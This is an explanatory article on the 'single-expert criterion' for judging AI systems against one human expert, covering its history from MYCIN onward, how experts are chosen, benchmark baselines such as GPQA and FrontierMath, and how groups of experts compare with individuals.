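# Matching a single human expert as a minimum bar for AI

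## The criterion and its origins

The single-expert criterion is a proposed minimum standard for artificial intelligence (AI). It requires an AI system to do at least as well on any specific question as one human expert would. Researchers have run similar tests comparing machines with skilled people since the 1970s, when a Stanford University program was tested against the university's own infectious disease specialists at prescribing antibiotics.

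The standard is a human expert's performance rather than perfect accuracy. Experts make mistakes, so a system can make them as often as the expert does and still meet the standard.

### The condition in notation

Let Q be a set of questions. For each question q in Q, name a human expert, e(q), and fix a scoring rule that gives every answer a number, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write S(q) for the system's expected score on q, meaning its average over many fresh attempts, and H(q) for the expected score of the expert e(q) on the same question. The system meets the criterion on Q if

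S(q) ≥ H(q) for every q in Q.

The condition applies to each question separately, so a system with the higher average over Q can still fail it.

The criterion uses expected scores because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. In *Benchmarking ChatGPT-3.5 and OpenAI o3 Against Clinical Pharmacists*, Alsaudi, Shilbayeh and Abu-Farha (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 60 multiple-choice questions. It got 50 right the first time and 42 right two weeks later with the same prompt, a drop that fell just short of statistical significance. Suppose a specialist gets a question right nine times in ten, so that H(q) is 0.9. A system that gets it right in 17 attempts out of 20 has an S(q) of 0.85 and falls short of the specialist, although a single attempt would probably have produced a correct answer.

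To estimate H(q), researchers need a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test the system takes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends testing people and systems under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Its baseline is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could outscore most of that sample and still answer questions about drugs less accurately than any pharmacist. Alsaudi and her co-authors used a baseline closer to the criterion, 25 clinical pharmacists, who averaged 69.7%. The conditions were not equal, though, because the pharmacists had two days and could consult books and trusted online sources.

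Scoring also needs a reference answer, which the scorers treat as correct. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the Stanford program, distinguishes between using what eventually turns out to be right and using what a human expert says when given the same information as the machine. In medicine the outcome is often a poor guide, since patients can die despite the best available treatment and recover despite bad treatment. But if the reference answer comes from the same expert the system is compared with, H(q) equals 1 by construction, and the system can at best tie.

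### One question, put to a pharmacologist and to a model

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban wants to add the painkiller diclofenac. Their doctor asks a pharmacologist and a language model how serious the interaction is. The pharmacologist answers "moderate" and the model answers "major". Whether the model did at least as well depends on how one defines four terms in the criterion: "at least as well", "expert", "single" and "question".

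Judging whether a model does "at least as well" as an expert requires a reference answer, and the standard references conflict for this pair of drugs. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, compared three databases that clinicians use. Micromedex lists apixaban with diclofenac as a major interaction, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. Only the model is right if Micromedex is the reference, and only the pharmacologist is right if Drugs.com is. If Lexicomp is the reference, both are wrong, but the model still meets the criterion because it did as well as the pharmacologist. The databases often disagree, giving the same severity rating to only 39 of the 107 drug pairs that appeared in all three.

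Test designers can settle such conflicts by deciding which answer counts as correct. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, took their severity categories from one database and had three board-certified pharmacists review all 750 test cases, with disagreements resolved by consensus. This produces a usable answer key, but because the key draws on several experts and a database, a single pharmacist may well fall short of it. A system can also fall short of the key and still match that pharmacist.

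The word "expert" covers a wide range of people. Alsaudi and her co-authors admitted anyone with a relevant degree, a current post and six months of clinical experience. On the 40 questions where one of the listed options was correct, their pharmacists got between 25 and 35 right. In its first run, o3 got 36, one more than the best pharmacist. *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes the same ambiguity with radiologists, where a system can be better than the average person, than the average expert, or than all but the very best. Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework addresses this by defining its levels as percentiles of skilled adults.

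"Single" rules out a committee, but it leaves open whether a pharmacologist may call a colleague or consult a database that condenses the judgement of many others, and whether the same person remains the comparison when the next question is about kidney surgery. Averaging the scores of 25 pharmacists also does not give the score of any one of them.

The "question" might be whether the two drugs interact at all, how badly they interact, or what this particular patient should take instead, and performance depends heavily on which it is. In tests by Blotske and her colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, was right 86.6% of the time when picking which of two drugs interacts with a third, but 71.3% of the time when finding the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. Newer models do better on tasks of this sort. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, from March 2026,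 reported a 95% detection rate for GPT-5 over 40 invented anaesthesia cases. But a detection rate does not show whether a model grades the danger as a pharmacologist would. The conditions under which the expert answers also matter, and the researcher Richard Ngo has proposed stating a time limit for the human.

### A family of proposals

The criterion in this exact form has no known single author. Its central idea, finding out how well experts do before deciding how well a machine must do, goes back at least to the evaluation of MYCIN, the Stanford antibiotics program. In two early studies, a majority of the specialists who reviewed MYCIN's advice approved it in about 75% of cases. This disappointed its developers, who had wanted 90% before letting anyone use it on patients. As *The Problem of Evaluation* recounts, they did not know what rating a human specialist would get.

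Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, supplied the missing scores for human experts. They gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, and to a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, so none of them came near the earlier bar of 90%. A later analysis of the same data showed that any two evaluators disagreed about a prescription roughly four times in ten.

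MYCIN's total score over ten cases was higher than each individual specialist's. This result is weaker than the condition that S(q) ≥ H(q) for every question, and ten cases is a small sample. In three of them, MYCIN's choice did not get majority approval from the evaluators.

Edward Feigenbaum turned the comparison into a general test. He had worked since 1965 on expert systems, which are programs that, like MYCIN, rely on a large store of knowledge about one field. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he started from Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He thought that this test mostly measures breadth, and he wanted one for the quality of reasoning, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me".

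His version has two players, a computer and an elite scientist, and runs in three fields that the organisers choose in advance, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. The scientist and the judge come from the same field, and both must be members of the US National Academies. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague, and then has to say which player is human. The organisers can repeat the game with other pairs of academicians to improve the statistics. They can also confine the exchange to the jargon of the field, so that the computer's command of everyday language does not decide the result. The computer meets the challenge if the judge in one of the three fields cannot reliably tell the two apart.

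Feigenbaum's test is oddly both strict and lenient, since the human opponent is among the best in the country, yet the computer may lose in two fields out of three. The larger difference from the single-expert criterion is that Feigenbaum's judge looks for resemblance to a human expert. Feigenbaum recognized that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to pick out, because it would offer solutions and theories that no human had yet reached. Such a machine would fail his test but easily pass the single-expert criterion. *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (2022) built on his design and aimed to assess any kind of performance by an AI system and a human expert.

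The next proposal used exam marks instead of a guess about identity. In *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, Anthony (2016) asked forecasters on the site Metaculus to predict the result of an exam. Three expert interviewers ask a machine and three graduate students the same questions. The students are from leading research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The exam lasts two hours, and the interviewers design it to favour the humans. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult another person. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are. The machine reaches parity if it outscores at least two of the three students.

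Here a machine that is better than the humans passes, as it should. But "outscores" is stricter than "at least as well", since a tie does not count. The machine can also pass even if the third student beats it. If the questions cover all three subjects, the physicist must answer many questions outside physics, and on those is a weaker opponent than a specialist would be. About 2,800 forecasters have taken part, and the site has shown a 96% chance of parity before 2040.

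Andrew Ng's more recent proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to their co-author Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Definitions differ on how broad and how good such a system must be. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. AI Impacts (2014) lists related notions, including machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a University of California article, Johnson presents a looser view from academics at the San Diego campus, who do not require AGI to master every cognitive task because no individual human can do them all.

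*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that uses a job as its unit. The test subject, either a computer or a skilled professional, has the internet access, browser and video-call software that a remote worker would have. A judge designs several days of work. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

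Ng has two complaints about existing tests. Contestants in the Loebner Prize, a competition that staged Turing's test, gained more from faking typing errors than from showing intelligence. Developers also end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any test set published in advance, so Ng's judge keeps the task secret until the test begins. His human standard is someone a business might hire, which is well below Feigenbaum's. He gives no scoring rule and does not say how many different jobs a system must do well before the result counts as general.

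### Why one expert

For most people, consulting a professional means consulting a single expert. Feigenbaum, writing in an office between Stanford's mathematics department and its medical school, remarked that in a medical emergency he would ask his colleagues to rush him to the doctors. The mathematicians were among the most powerful reasoners in the world, but they lacked the medical knowledge. A person chooses the right field and then usually takes the advice of whoever is on duty. If an AI system does at least as well as that professional on the question, the person who asks the system instead gets an answer that is no worse, whereas a system below that level would leave them worse off. One expert is therefore an attractive minimum, and a more lenient one than faultless output. McNeilly's *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect* defends a similar standard, the "Best Available Human Option"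 in the specific situation.

Some studies make exactly this comparison. Doctors and other health professionals send questions about medicines to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School, where physicians answer them. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared 70 of those replies, to queries from the summer and autumn of 2023, with replies from ChatGPT 3.5. Three evaluators who did not know the source of each reply all preferred the physicians' replies. The model is long out of date, but the design is still good because the people who sent the queries would have relied on the physicians' answers.

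The best available human is not always a single expert. In a remote village it may be a nurse, or nobody, and a system well short of a specialist would still be worth consulting. At a large hospital it may be several specialists working together, and a system that only matches one of them could leave the patient worse off. A consultation also involves more than giving an answer. One evaluator in the second MYCIN study objected that a doctor would have to see such a patient to judge. A pharmacologist who doesn't know enough about a case can also say so and send the doctor to someone else, but scoring her answer 1 or 0 gives her no credit for doing that.

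## Who counts as the expert

To apply the criterion, researchers must name an expert e(q) for every question q. They can choose by credentials, reputation among peers or measured performance, which do not always give the same answer. For example, a political scientist with a doctorate and a think tank post might forecast no better than chance, while an amateur with no relevant qualification forecasts well.

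The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average forecaster was about as accurate as random guessing. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found volunteers from ordinary occupations whose forecasts stayed accurate from year to year.

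### Credentials

In most AI evaluations, researchers choose experts by credentials because they can check a degree before the test begins. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, the researchers hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience. They also asked for a year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two years of programming in Python, and checked résumés. The biologists' mean score became the human baseline.

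Other teams use different criteria. Alsaudi and her co-authors accepted pharmacists with six months of clinical experience. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments. In its baseline group, 74.4% hold doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% only bachelor's degrees.

If credentials determine who is an expert, the think-tank forecaster qualifies and the amateur does not, even though the amateur would have set a higher bar. The forecaster's H(q) on a yes-or-no question is then 0.5, so a program that tosses a coin meets the criterion.

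People can also be experts without credentials. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident landed. Some of the official advice was unworkable because the government scientists, despite their degrees, lacked the farmers' knowledge of how their sheep grazed and how the fells differed. Collins and Evans count the farmers as experts by experience.

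How well a credential indicates expertise depends on the field. A pharmacist's licence shows that the holder has passed exams on questions much like the one about apixaban and diclofenac, whereas a doctorate in political science does not certify skill at forecasting. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau found good expert judgement in fields such as weather forecasting and livestock judging, and poor judgement in clinical psychology and stockbroking. He attributed much of the difference to the nature of the task, including whether similar problems recur and whether experts get feedback.

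### Reputation among peers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between two people who claim expertise but disagree. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each person gives, how many other experts agree, what other experts think of each person's competence, signs of interest or bias, and past record. Reputation combines the second and third kinds. Feigenbaum relied on reputation when he required his human player to be a member of the US National Academies, whose existing members elect new ones.

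Goldman's main worry about agreement is that it may not be independent. Suppose that X believes a claim, and that Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes. Then

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) = P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false) = 1,

and learning that Y agrees should not change anyone's confidence in the claim. The same goes for a thousand disciples. Y's agreement is evidence only to the extent that Y would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A whole school of forecasters can therefore hold one another in high regard without any of them being accurate. In Tetlock's data the forecasters whom journalists sought out most were, if anything, less accurate than their obscure colleagues.

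Choosing experts by reputation can include forecasters who do no better than chance, and it excludes amateurs until somebody in the field notices them. It can also include people who cannot do the work. Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do what practitioners do, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the work as practitioners do. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

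This result weakens the single-expert criterion less than it seems to. If Collins answers a question as well as the physicist does, he sets the same bar on that question. The distinction between them matters when the task is to design a detector or find the fault in one.

### Measured performance

Goldman thought past record might be the best evidence a layperson can get. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. *The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) quotes a definition by the psychologist Fernand Gobet that also uses results: an expert "obtains results vastly superior to those obtained by the majority of the population". Fulbright prefers results because many people who are knowledgeable and skilled in a field are still not experts in it.

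This account correctly excludes the think-tank forecaster and admits the amateur. But Gobet's wording sets too low a bar for AI in technical fields. Most people know nothing about anticoagulants, so a second-year pharmacy student's results on drug interactions are vastly superior to the majority's, and the student would count as an expert. A comparison with other people who answer such questions professionally would be more useful.

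Measuring performance also requires reference answers, which may not exist or may conflict, as the three drug databases did. Shanteau, David Weiss and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Performance-Based Assessment of Expertise* (2002). They reasoned that an expert should give different judgements of cases that differ, and the same judgement when the same case comes up again. Their index, known as CWS after Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau, is the ratio

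CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

Suppose that someone grades n cases on r occasions each. Let x(i, j) be the grade for case i on occasion j, m(i) the person's average grade for case i, and M the average of all the grades. Then

discrimination = r × Σ (m(i) − M)² / (n − 1),

inconsistency = ΣΣ (x(i, j) − m(i))² / (n(r − 1)).

CWS can be calculated without knowing how dangerous any drug pair really is. Suppose two pharmacologists each grade the danger of three drug pairs from 0 to 10, and grade them again a month later. One gives 1 and 3 to the first pair, 4 and 6 to the second, and 7 and 9 to the third. Her averages are 2, 5 and 8, her discrimination is 18 and her inconsistency is 2, so her CWS is 9. The other gives 2 and 6, then 5 and 3, then 9 and 5. His discrimination and inconsistency are both 6, so his CWS is 1, meaning his grades differ between pairs no more than chance would produce.

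But a high CWS does not prove expertise. A doctor who graded drug pairs by the alphabetical order of their names would discriminate sharply and never contradict himself. Shanteau and his colleagues accepted that a person can be consistently wrong, so the index is better at ruling people out than at confirming that they are experts. It is also a poor way to compare an expert with a machine. A program that always returns the same output for the same input has an inconsistency of zero, so its CWS is infinite as long as it grades any two cases differently, however bad its answers are.

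Measured performance is the best of the three accounts for the single-expert criterion, because H(q) measures performance. Credentials are still useful for deciding whom to invite. But researchers who invite a group and take the top scorer as their expert should test that person again on new questions, since some of the top score will have been luck.

### How narrow expertise is

Expertise depends partly on a large memory for situations in one field. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild them from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost nearly all the advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Fulbright cites estimates that an expert has at least 50,000 pieces of knowledge specific to the field and about 10,000 hours of experience. Researchers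 have disputed both figures, but if they are even roughly right, few people have time to become expert in many fields.

A field in this sense is much narrower than the name on a degree suggests. A physicist with a PhD on superconductors may be at undergraduate level in general relativity, or below it if she last studied the subject twenty years ago. Neurologists tend to forget the nerves that never matter in the clinic.

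Some test designers match people to questions. *SciPredict* assigned each participant questions in their own subfield, so that a low score would not simply reflect a mismatch between person and question. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret machine learning experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks. It still paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first.

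This kind of matching assumes a "matched-specialist" reading of the criterion, in which a specialist in the relevant field answers each question. In the one-person reading, the same person answers every question. This is much easier for a machine to match, because the superconductor physicist also has to answer the questions on relativity and organic chemistry.

### Four expert figures for GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) shows how far the bar can move even when everyone defines experts by their credentials. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023. Specialists wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which guessing would give 25%. Other people who held or were pursuing PhDs in the same field then tried to answer them. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts, these experts got 65% right. Skilled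 people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending an average of more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access.

The experts scored 65% on all the questions Rein's team collected, before any filtering. The shortfall reflects flawed questions as well as gaps in the experts' knowledge, and even two people in the same subfield may know different things. Rein's team read the experts' explanations and found that in about a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the question writer, the expert later recognized a clear mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the score to 74%.

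The 74% is thus an estimate of the share of questions with an answer that experts would accept on reflection. It should not serve as H(q), because an expert who sees their mistake only after looking at the solution still gave a wrong answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes the adjustment as removing questions that the experts thought flawed, which would make 74% look like a fairer score for the experts.

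Most developers now report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question was included only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts answered it correctly or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. The experts scored 81.2% on this subset, and Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uses that score as its human baseline. But the score is inflated, because selecting questions by the experts' own answers removed most of the ones they got wrong.

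For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, OpenAI recruited a new group of people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They averaged 69.7%, or "just under 70%" in the news report that Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* reproduces. Because these people had no part in selecting the questions, their average is the better estimate of what a new expert would score. However, the announcement gives very little detail about them and does not say whether each person answered only questions from their own field.

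Whether o1 surpassed human experts depends on which of the two figures is used. It scored 77.3% on a single attempt, above the lower figure, so OpenAI could report that it was the first model to surpass human experts on this test. Stanford HAI uses the 81.2% figure and counts a later model, o3, as the first, with a score of 87.7% at the end of 2024.

Later sources have also mixed up which group of experts produced which figure. *FrontierScience*, a later OpenAI paper, gives an expert baseline of 70% and credits it to Rein's original paper. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, applies the 65% from the full set to the Diamond subset on its *All evaluations* page. Models have since passed all these figures, reaching 93% in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, so the confusion no longer affects whether they beat the average expert on GPQA, but it could easily affect the next test. In *STREAM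 (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe who their human participants were and how they recruited them.

MMMU, a second popular test, uses an even looser definition of an expert. It consists of college-level questions that combine text with images, and its human experts were college seniors, three to a subject, who could consult their textbooks. Its makers list scores of 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6% for the weakest, middle and best experts. OpenAI called o1 "competitive with human experts" at 78.2%, between the weakest and middle scores. Stanford HAI compares models with the best score, and the leading model of February 2026 still fell short of it by 0.4 percentage points.

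### Twelve accountants

Averages like those for GPQA don't show how much experts differ. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which the company Mercor hired 12 US-licensed certified public accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. Each worked through four scenarios based on the month-end close, when a business settles its accounts for the month. They had to find the right numbers in a company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results, without help from AI.

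The accountants' scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, with a mean of about 37%. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Each of its attempts took less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

Opus 5 matches each of the 12 accountants, but earlier models match only some of them. OpenAI's o3 passed the mean score in the spring of 2025. GPT-5, at about 69%, was well above the mean and well below the best score. A company testing whether GPT-5 was as good as "an accountant" could have got either answer, depending on which accountant took the test.

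Barton calls the participants junior accountants, but that label is uncertain because a professional licence and five years of work would make them experts under most of the credential rules above. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants' mean score was closer to the junior estimate, and nobody tested senior accountants.

Some of the spread probably comes from the tasks, which were originally designed to make AI models fail. Their requirements built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton acknowledges both points and adds that the study left out less structured work, such as dealing with clients. Mercor also sells such evaluations to AI developers, which gives it an interest in results that attract attention.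 The headline that AI now beats licensed accountants is more likely to reflect that interest than the finding that they differ enormously on the same task, but that finding is rough because only 12 people took part.

### A random expert, the median or the best

After scoring a group of experts, researchers still have to choose a bar. If F(s) is the share of experts who score below s, a system that scores s has a probability F(s) of beating an expert picked at random, ignoring ties. If the system scores at the median, half of the people who consult it would have got a better answer from the expert they would otherwise have seen. That share falls to one in ten if the system scores at the 90th percentile.

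ABC-Bench and Mercor both use the mean expert score, which may not describe any of the experts. Suppose five accountants score 0%, 10%, 20%, 65% and 90%. Their mean is 37% and their median is 20%, so a system that scores 30% beats three of the five but falls short of the mean.

If the bar is the best expert's score, its strictness depends on how many experts took the test. The best of k experts drawn at random from a profession will, on average, rank above a fraction k/(k + 1) of that profession. That is the 67th percentile for two experts and the 92nd for 12. *TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the bar. With only two experts, that bar is somewhat above the median. The best attempts on different tasks may also come from different people.

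Percentiles avoid this dependence on the size of the group. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them in their 2023 Levels of AGI, a scale reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). A system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The scale covers narrow systems as well as general ones, and the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo appear as narrow Virtuosos. A system that matches the median specialist is therefore only Competent, and one rated Expert outperforms most of the people whom a patient or client would call experts.

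It is hard to decide who counts as a skilled adult. Morris and her colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. That group includes hundreds of millions of people who never write for a living, and someone at its 90th percentile could well write worse than the median newspaper editor. For drug interactions, the skilled adults might be everyone who works in health care, or pharmacists, or the few pharmacologists who specialize in anticoagulants. The median pharmacologist would presumably rank near the top of all health care workers.

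The choice of comparison group can greatly change a model's rating, as OpenAI's results in competitive programming show. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for programming contests and found that it did better than 93% of competitors on Codeforces, a website that holds open contests. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best secondary school students, the same model placed in the 49th percentile. The comparison is not exact, because the contests differ in their problems and rules as well as their entrants. But if each set of competitors counts as the skilled population, the model is an Expert on Codeforces and just misses Competent at the Olympiad.

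More recent proposals use broader groups instead of skilled adults, as Burnell and colleagues did with their baseline. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". Such adults are easier to recruit, but they set a much lower bar on specialist questions.

For someone deciding whether to ask an AI instead of a professional, the most sensible bar is the median practising specialist in the question's field, or a higher percentile where a wrong answer would be dangerous. A modest sample is enough to estimate a median, but higher percentiles require many more people. Twelve accountants are too few to estimate the 99th percentile, and some specialties have fewer than a hundred members worldwide.

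## One expert or several

A system that matches the median specialist may still fall well short of a group of specialists, even if nobody in the group is better than the median specialist. The gap depends on how the group answers and how researchers score it. Members can answer separately and then average their answers or vote, which gives a pooled answer, or they can work on the question together. Researchers can also credit the group with every question that at least one member gets right, which gives its best-of-group score.

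### Votes and best answers

Suppose five pharmacologists each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right if at least three of them are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or which four pharmacologists are right. The vote is right about 84% of the time. All five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so the best-of-group score is about 99.8%. A system that gets 80% of such questions right does better than each pharmacologist but worse than their vote.

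Voting only helps if each voter is right more often than wrong, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If each pharmacologist had a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 32% of the time. Even in a strong group, most members can be wrong on a few questions, perhaps because they share a mistaken belief about a particular drug. A vote can therefore raise the group's average score while lowering its score on those questions, where it sets a lower bar than a single expert would.

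The best-of-group score is never lower than any member's score, but the group may be unable to achieve it in practice. A doctor who hears "moderate" from two pharmacologists and "major" from three can be fairly sure that somebody is right, without knowing who. The score is useful when people can check answers easily, as programmers can by running code against tests. Otherwise it mostly rises with the variety of answers, even when that variety is random. Five people who toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question have a best-of-group score of 97%, although their majority vote is right only half the time. *TasteVal* sets this kind of bar by using the best human attempt at each task.

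### Why correlated errors limit the gain

Experts in the same field rarely make independent errors, because they have read the same textbooks and consult the same databases. Suppose the standard textbook is wrong on one question in five, and all five pharmacologists follow it. On the other questions each is right 87.5% of the time, so each still scores 70% overall. Their majority vote is right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent, and their best-of-group score falls from 99.8% to 80%. Adding more pharmacologists who rely on the same textbook cannot raise either figure above 80%.

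The same limit applies to numerical estimates, such as how much a drug will raise a patient's blood pressure. Suppose that n experts each make an error with an average of zero and a variance of s², and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is r. The variance of their average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², divided by n²:

(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

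If s = 10, r = 0.3 and n = 5, this comes to 100 × (0.3 + 0.14) = 44. The typical error is the square root of 44, about 6.6, compared with 10 for one expert. If the five experts' errors were independent, it would be about 4.5.

As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change. With a correlation of 0.3, the typical error cannot fall below 5.5, so a thousand of these experts are less accurate than five independent ones. If r = 1, as with Goldman's disciples who believe whatever their master believes, the group is no better than one person. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction, so if all the experts overestimate by five units, their average does too.

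A group outperforms one expert most when its members have learned different things. If everyone in a field has the same training, a system that matches one expert is already close to matching a poll of the field's experts.

### Teams and the FrontierMath competition

A team can do better than a poll because its members can divide the work, correct one another and combine what each of them knows. In 2006 the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues had students work out a code in which each letter stood for a digit. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of students working alone. But a confident member can talk the others out of a correct answer, which cannot happen when people vote separately. Some proposals for AI use groups of people as the bar, including Richard Ngo's extension of his time-limited comparison.

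In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI compared teams of mathematicians with an AI model. It had earlier built FrontierMath, a test of 300 questions ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that Fields medallists find hard. For a human baseline, it gathered about 40 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, some exceptional undergraduates and others with graduate training in a relevant field. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours to work on 23 problems. They could write code and use the internet, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

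Seven of the problems were accessible to strong undergraduates. The other 16 were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the experts taking part. These problems counted double towards the prizes, and teams earned an extra point for each area in which they solved a problem.

Individual teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium reasoning setting, solved 22%, or five problems. Counting every problem solved by at least one team, the teams' combined score was 35%, or eight problems, including all five that o4-mini solved. The model was slightly ahead of the average team but well behind the combined score.

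For the 35% figure, the humans had up to eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. But the 19% figure is probably too low, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced fields. Epoch AI therefore estimated human performance on these problems at around 20% to 30%, between the two figures.

The teams' results were also far from independent. If each team had had a separate 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would have solved about 81% of the problems. Instead, the eight teams gave about 35 correct answers, all to the same 8 of the 23 problems, with an average of four or five teams solving each of those. Adding more teams of the same kind would probably have raised the combined score very little.

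It is harder to estimate how people would score on all of FrontierMath. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the full test. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same correction put o4-mini at about 37%, and it actually scored 19% on the full test. The easier competition problems may have been unusually easy for their level, in which case the adjusted human scores are also too high.

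No one took part alone, so the competition does not give a single expert's score. A team of five had nearly an hour of combined working time per problem, but one person would have had less than 12 minutes. Under those limits, o4-mini would almost certainly have beaten the average participant working alone. With several days, a specialist might have solved problems that the teams never reached. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

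Models have since far exceeded these scores. The competition problems came from the first three tiers of FrontierMath, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, a later set of even harder research problems. The models' scores are for a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so some of the 23 in the competition may have been faulty too.

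AI systems also score higher with more attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs, but 17% across both, because each run solved some problems the other missed. In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems from research mathematics and had 30 expert reviewers grade the solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. ProofCouncil, which is built on Astra and uses far more computation, solved nine, at a cost of $1,888 instead of $36. Together, the five systems solved all ten. A comparison that credits people with the best answer in a group should therefore also allow the AI several attempts, or at least report how many each side had.

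### Human groups on a common scale

A second way to compare one expert with several is to put both on the same scale as AI models. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had developed a method, known as the Rosetta Stone, for ranking models that had not all taken the same tests. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test, and predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

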